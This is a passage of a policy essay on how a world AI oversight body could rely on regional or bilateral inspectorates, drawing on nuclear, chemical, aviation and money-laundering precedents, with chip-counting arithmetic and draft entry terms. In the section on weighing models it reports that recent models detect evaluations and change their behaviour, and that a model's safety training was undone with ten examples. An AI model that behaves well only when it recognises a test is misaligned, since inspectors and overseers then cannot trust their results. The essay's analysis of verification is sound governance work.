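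| Chemical weapons clause | The Convention, as the Executive Council applies it | The partner countries, with the OPCW monitoring | Probably the Executive Council | The country with the weapons |
| Money-laundering evaluations | FATF | The regional team, with reviewers working mainly from documents | FATF, which decides which regional bodies it recognises | The country for its controls, the regional body for its report |
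| Regional aviation oversight | ICAO sets the minimum | Regional inspectors, with ICAO auditing | The countries that delegated the work | Each country |

None of the five lets the regional or bilateral partner set its own minimum standard. A partner may add stricter rules, as EASA can for European aviation, but the world body's requirements still apply.

The arrangements differ much more in who gathers the evidence. The IAEA measures nuclear material itself in both regions. FATF usually relies on what the regional team saw and recorded, and the regional body's report then serves as the global assessment of that country. No other arrangement here comes as close to letting a regional finding stand in for a global one. The risk is reasonable for FATF because it mostly assesses laws, court cases and bank supervision, which outsiders can read about and check later, and an overgenerous grade can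 be corrected in the next round. A nuclear inspectorate's mistake may not be correctable in time, because plutonium it fails to notice is missing may be made into a bomb before anyone checks again.

A world body finds it hardest to stop relying on another inspectorate when it has no inspectors to send instead. The IAEA already works in the same plants as its partners and can increase its effort at fairly short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no explicit procedure for reversing a decision to cut back verification, but the American analysis assumes that the Council could restore it in full and make the country concerned pay. The OPCW would then have needed enough trained inspectors for the world's largest stockpiles, and it would have had little reason to keep them on the payroll while the United States and Russia did the work. ICAO has never had inspectors who could replace those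 of a regional body, so if a regional body collapsed, its member states would have to rebuild their own inspectorates.

A shared inspectorate can also spread one failure across several countries. If the six countries in the aviation example all depend on one specialist who misses a fault in their maintenance rules, ICAO could find the same shortcoming in six audits. Each government would have to answer for it separately, although none could fix it alone.

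## Could regional or bilateral AI monitoring meet a world body's entry terms?

No world body inspects AI development, though several have been proposed. If one were created, a group of states that wanted to do its own inspecting would face much the same bargaining as Euratom's members did in the 1960s.

### The proposals

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's rules and regulators for civilian AI met an international standard, and leave the country to supervise its own companies. To give the certificate value, members would refuse imports of goods whose production involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The idea borrows from civil aviation and from FATF, where a world body also judges national systems.

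Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would put the world body's inspectors much closer to the machines. Belfield's International AI Agency would set standards for frontier models (the largest and most capable ones), monitor the companies and data centres that train them, and help other countries share the benefits. A supporting "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not certified.

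Neither design gives a regional inspectorate a defined role, but the choice between them largely determines what it could take over. If the world body only certifies regulators, a bloc with one AI law and one regulator could ask for a single certificate, and the world body would then rely almost entirely on that regulator's inspections. Euratom's members originally wanted the IAEA to audit Euratom in roughly this way. If the world body inspects projects itself, a regional inspectorate can be at most its partner. Belfield sees the two designs as ends of a spectrum, so a compromise is possible.

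Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages. National AI institutes would test new models and exchange data, governments would harmonise their rules at AI summits, and remote monitoring and trial inspections of data centres would come later. The starting group is mostly American allies. Belfield also outlines a joint US-led project to train frontier models, which would leave agreements with adversaries until last.

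Critics of this order object that a "club" of advanced countries would deepen global inequality, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of those works attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to Soviet suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance. An allied AI inspectorate would invite the same suspicion from China.

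*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues, from the point of view of countries outside the club, for a multilateral body that would do for AI something like what the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. Under the proposal, checks built into the chips would support the body, and poorer countries could keep using models that they can download and adapt.

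In September 2026, shortly before world leaders met at the UN, a candidate for secretary-general called for nuclear-style regulation of AI, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published later that month, warns that AI arms control will fail unless somebody can check commitments, and suggests that Australia could do the checking. A third country would be neither a regional partner nor a rival, but Australia is an American ally, so China might see it as little different from a rival.

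Vadim Kozyulin, of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

### Why start with a region or a pair of rivals

A treaty with more than 100 members could take many years to negotiate, but a few governments could start inspecting much sooner. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with methods and legal powers that governments can extend quickly once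 they have the political will. ABACC is a good precedent because it was already inspecting when Argentina and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A small arrangement also exposes secrets to fewer people. In 1964, France worried that an IAEA inspector could come from any country. That worry would be even more serious for an AI data centre, where the most valuable thing is often a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, while a visitor who sees a centrifuge still has to build one. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that countries need a high degree of trust to share information about complex technology, because each side risks exposing something sensitive. Allies are more likely to have that trust.

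Better tools might weaken the secrecy argument. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. If this works, a world body could use it as safely as a regional one.

Rivals have the best reason to inspect each other closely. Former American officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read this argument too, and it gives them a reason to reveal as little as possible.

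Despite the failure of the Korean inspections in 1992, bitter rivals can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did for decades. Under START I, their first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, each country could make routine and short-notice inspections in the other, and inspectors kept a round-the-clock watch at certain sites (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both governments could already observe by satellite much of what they were agreeing to show. Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, so the parties to an AI agreement would start with much less knowledge.

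### Three candidates and their powers

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the existing candidates. Like Euratom's inspectorate, it is part of the European Commission. Under the 2024 AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, and can test a model through its interface or its source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gomes notes that the Act's stricter duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

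The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies if they offer their models in Europe, whereas Euratom inspects only what is on its members' territory. But the Act does not give the AI Office a right to enter a data centre and count chips. It also exempts military and national security uses, as well as research and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore train a powerful model and keep it for its own researchers with little oversight from the AI Office. The office could take over reporting and some testing for a world body, but it is not yet an inspectorate like Euratom.

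An arrangement between the United States and China would cover far more of the industry, but so far the two governments have agreed to little more than talks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed guardrails and a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state groups (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters, 2026). On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. His proposal left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counted that month's discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

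During Xi Jinping's state visit a few days later, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. China's public summary did not mention this. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, a week later neither government had announced a date for the November round, named the AI incident channel's staff or defined an incident. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests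 that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

A hotline like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but a world body could not rely on it, because each government decides what to report and neither can visit the other's sites to check for omissions.

The network of national AI institutes is the most international of the three. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Belfield quotes an agreement between the British and American institutes to run at least one joint test of a public model and explore exchanging staff. The network has no treaty and cannot compel a company or a government to show it anything.

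The institutes' main value to a world body would be their shared test methods. Belfield points out that if the institutes agreed on the best way to test for a particular danger, and their governments put that into law, they would in effect have created an international standard. A world AI body could then have a published standard for its partners before it had any inspectors. The IAEA still lacks such a standard.

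### Counting chips, weighing models

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them exactly. Plutonium has to be weighed, which is inexact, and some of the powder can get stuck in pipes. If a data centre has 100,000 AI chips at one stocktaking, then receives 20,000 more and scraps 5,000, it should have 115,000 at the next. If inspectors count 114,200, then 800 chips are missing. Baker estimates that inspecting chips would cost about the same as countries already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less, provided the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres.

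It is much harder to say how much those 800 chips matter. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the significant quantity of plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the number of chips that could train a model above a regulatory threshold. In 2024 several governments were using a threshold of about 10²⁶ calculations. Assume that one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and that the training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is:

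10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

By this measure, 800 chips are a minor problem. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) warns that better training methods steadily reduce the computing power a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. The critical mass of plutonium does not change like this. If the computing power required halved every year, after three years about 3,600 chips could produce a model that once needed 29,000.

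A real smuggling case falls between the two figures. Gomes reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Training the model on them would take about a year and a half under the original requirement, but less than ten weeks if the requirement halved each year for three years.

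Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than before. This would help, but a regional inspectorate and a world body would have to change their rules together. Otherwise a bloc could accurately report no violations of a limit that the world body no longer used.

Measuring a model's abilities directly would avoid the problem, but there is no agreed way to do it and no unit of capability comparable to a kilogram. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests find only the dangers somebody has thought to test for. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this.

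That is a particular problem for two inspectorates that check each other. A uranium sample's properties don't depend on whether anyone is testing it, so when Euratom and the IAEA measure duplicate samples, a disagreement exposes a mistake or a lie. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, both inspectorates could get the same misleading result, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

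Copying a model is harder still to detect. Removing 3 kg of plutonium leaves a plant 3 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place and the chip count correct. A regional inspectorate could verify every data centre in its territory without learning that a copy was running on another continent.

No inspectorate could keep track of every copy and modification of AI models. Many models are free to download. Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, had more than two million public models by 2025, and people can run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a commercial model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

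A monitoring system would do better to concentrate on training. The finished model may be software, but training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. Belfield makes this point in reply to critics who say that inspectors can't monitor AI because it is only software. Belfield also acknowledges that more efficient training methods, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the whole plan.

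Even then, most regions would have little to inspect. The United States has about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters, and China has about 15%, according to figures Gomes takes from the research group Epoch AI. Perfect inspectorates everywhere else would together cover about a tenth of that performance. The AI Office can ask questions about an American model sold in Europe, but it would need American consent to visit the site where it was trained.

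That leaves the United States and China, where the inspector would also be a competitor. Bessent told CNBC during the Beijing summit that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China in AI. China could hardly expect a US inspector to ignore a clever training method. Allies also compete in AI, and if an inspectorate borrowed its inspectors from industry, as ABACC does, it would be sending engineers from one laboratory into a rival's.

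### Forty data centres

Suppose a bloc declares 40 data centres. Its own inspectorate checks all of them, and the world body checks eight at random. To keep the example simple, assume that the world body's check always exposes a false declaration. If the regional inspectorate conceals one, the chance that the world body checks that site is 8/40, or 20%. If it conceals two, the chance that the world body checks at least one of them is:

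1 − (32/40 × 31/39) ≈ 0.36

The world body cannot select a data centre that the bloc never declared, because it draws its eight sites from the bloc's list.

The world body would have to check 27 of the 40 declared sites to have a 90% chance of exposing at least one of two false declarations, and 36 if there were only one. If it instead drew eight sites afresh every quarter, its chance of catching a single false declaration within a year would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If only five of the sites were large enough to train a frontier model, it could also visit all five every time and draw three of the other 35 at random. It would then be certain to expose a false declaration at a large site, and would have a 9% chance in each round of exposing one at a small site.

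None of this would help find an undeclared 41st site, and the IAEA's inspectors had the same blind spot before the Additional Protocol. Baker notes that every weapons programme they missed ended or came to light before producing a weapon. A hidden AI project might leave less time to discover it, since the training run in the earlier calculation takes only 100 days.

Evidence of an undeclared site therefore has to come from outside the bloc's list, and chip sales are the most promising source. Suppose manufacturers' records show a million chips delivered to the bloc, but the 40 declared sites hold 940,000. The bloc would have to explain the other 60,000, enough for two of the 29,000-chip training runs. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, so the world body could get most of the figures from a few firms outside the bloc. Al Ramiah and colleagues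 propose a global register that would track each chip from the factory to its current owner.

These records would be less useful for a country that made its own chips. Smugglers can also falsify them, as the network Gomes describes did with its shipping papers. Baker adds that the rules would fail if developers could use ordinary commercial chips instead of the ones inspectors track.

Electricity use can reveal a very large site. Belfield expects the biggest training runs to need 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. Smaller runs are much harder to spot. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts, which a factory or an ordinary data centre might also use. Inspectors can use meter readings to find a building, but not to learn what the computers inside are doing.

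Sometimes only an insider can expose a hidden programme. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and that an Iranian opposition group revealed hidden nuclear work in 2002. A large AI project employs many people who might talk. They would need protection and a way to contact the world body directly, because a whistleblower who suspected the regional inspectorate of a cover-up would not want to report to it.

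Together these sources could do a good deal. Suppose chip records have a 40% chance of revealing the hidden site, electricity data 20% and insiders 25%, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them works is:

1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.64

These figures are invented, and they measure only the chance of finding a lead. To confirm a lead, the world body needs the right to visit sites that are not on the list. If its rights covered only agreed sites, as the IAEA's extra rights under the US–Saudi agreement do, it could suspect the 41st data centre for years without being able to inspect it.

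### Draft entry terms

The Chemical Weapons Convention's conditions for relying on a bilateral agreement are a useful start, but the nuclear record supports more specific terms. A world AI body could ask any bloc or pair of countries to accept these:

| Term | Draft wording | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Own conclusions | The world body reaches its own conclusion about each state and treats the regional inspectorate's findings as evidence. | The Quadripartite Agreement's Protocol |
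| Raw evidence | The regional inspectorate gives the world body its chip counts, usage records and full test results, as well as its reports. | ABACC's duty to send the IAEA its inspection reports |
| Random checks | The world body chooses sites at random and does not tell the regional inspectorate its choice in advance. | The IAEA's duplicates of Euratom's samples |
| Undeclared sites | The world body must look for undeclared sites, and each state must give it access to any place where it has grounds to suspect one. | The Additional Protocol |
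| Withdrawal of reliance | The world body can stop relying on the regional inspectorate by its own decision and take over the inspections. | The conditions on reduced IAEA inspection in the 1973 Euratom agreement |

The first term requires some duplication, because the joining states have to pay for a second team and let it into their data centres, though it can be much smaller than their own. Without this term, the bloc would in effect certify itself, and other groups of countries would ask for the same privilege, as American officials feared in the 1960s. Under a US–Chinese arrangement, third countries might also suspect that the two leading AI powers had agreed to overlook each other's violations, and they would have no independent finding to reassure them.

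Companies would object most to handing over raw evidence, because usage records could show a competitor how much computing power a new model took. The world body could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises, as the IAEA does with some design documents in Europe. If it received only summaries, it could check that they were consistent but not that they were true. Full test results are especially important for models that recognise tests, because a reported pass is worth little if an examiner cannot look for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

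Random checks are less of a burden. They interrupt work at only a few sites, though the joining states must have security clearances ready for visitors without knowing which sites they will go to. Dropping this entry term to avoid that burden would be a mistake, because a regional inspectorate that knew in advance which eight sites would be checked could report honestly on those and lie about the others.

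The duty to look for undeclared sites would be the hardest for governments to accept. Armies and intelligence agencies run large data centres, and few governments would want foreigners in them. Governments would probably ask for an exemption like those in the Euratom Treaty and the AI Act. But a government can train a frontier model in a military data centre as well as in a civilian one, so a complete exemption would leave room for the kind of project that other countries fear most. One compromise would let inspectors count the chips at a military site without learning what they were computing. If the joining states refused even that, the world body should limit its conclusion to declared civilian sites, as the IAEA limits its finding for Brazil to declared material.

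The last term gives the states less certainty than they wanted from the arrangement, but New START, the successor to START I, shows why a world body needs it. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia stopped on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither could send inspectors to check. A world body that left AI inspections to two rivals could likewise lose all its evidence over a dispute unrelated to AI.

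A right to take over is useful only if the world body can find enough inspectors. In the example of 40 data centres, it would have to go from eight inspections to 40, which takes about five times as many inspectors. The joining states could help pay for a reserve, perhaps of specialists with other jobs whom the world body could call up, as ABACC does with its inspectors. The reserve would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, so governments would be tempted to cut it.

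None of the three candidates could accept all these terms today. The AI Office would need a right to enter data centres, and the network of institutes would need a treaty. The United States and China would have to move from reporting incidents to inspecting each other. A world body that wanted them as members from the start could admit them provisionally, but it should set a deadline for meeting the terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group set no deadline when it made its exception for regional arrangements.
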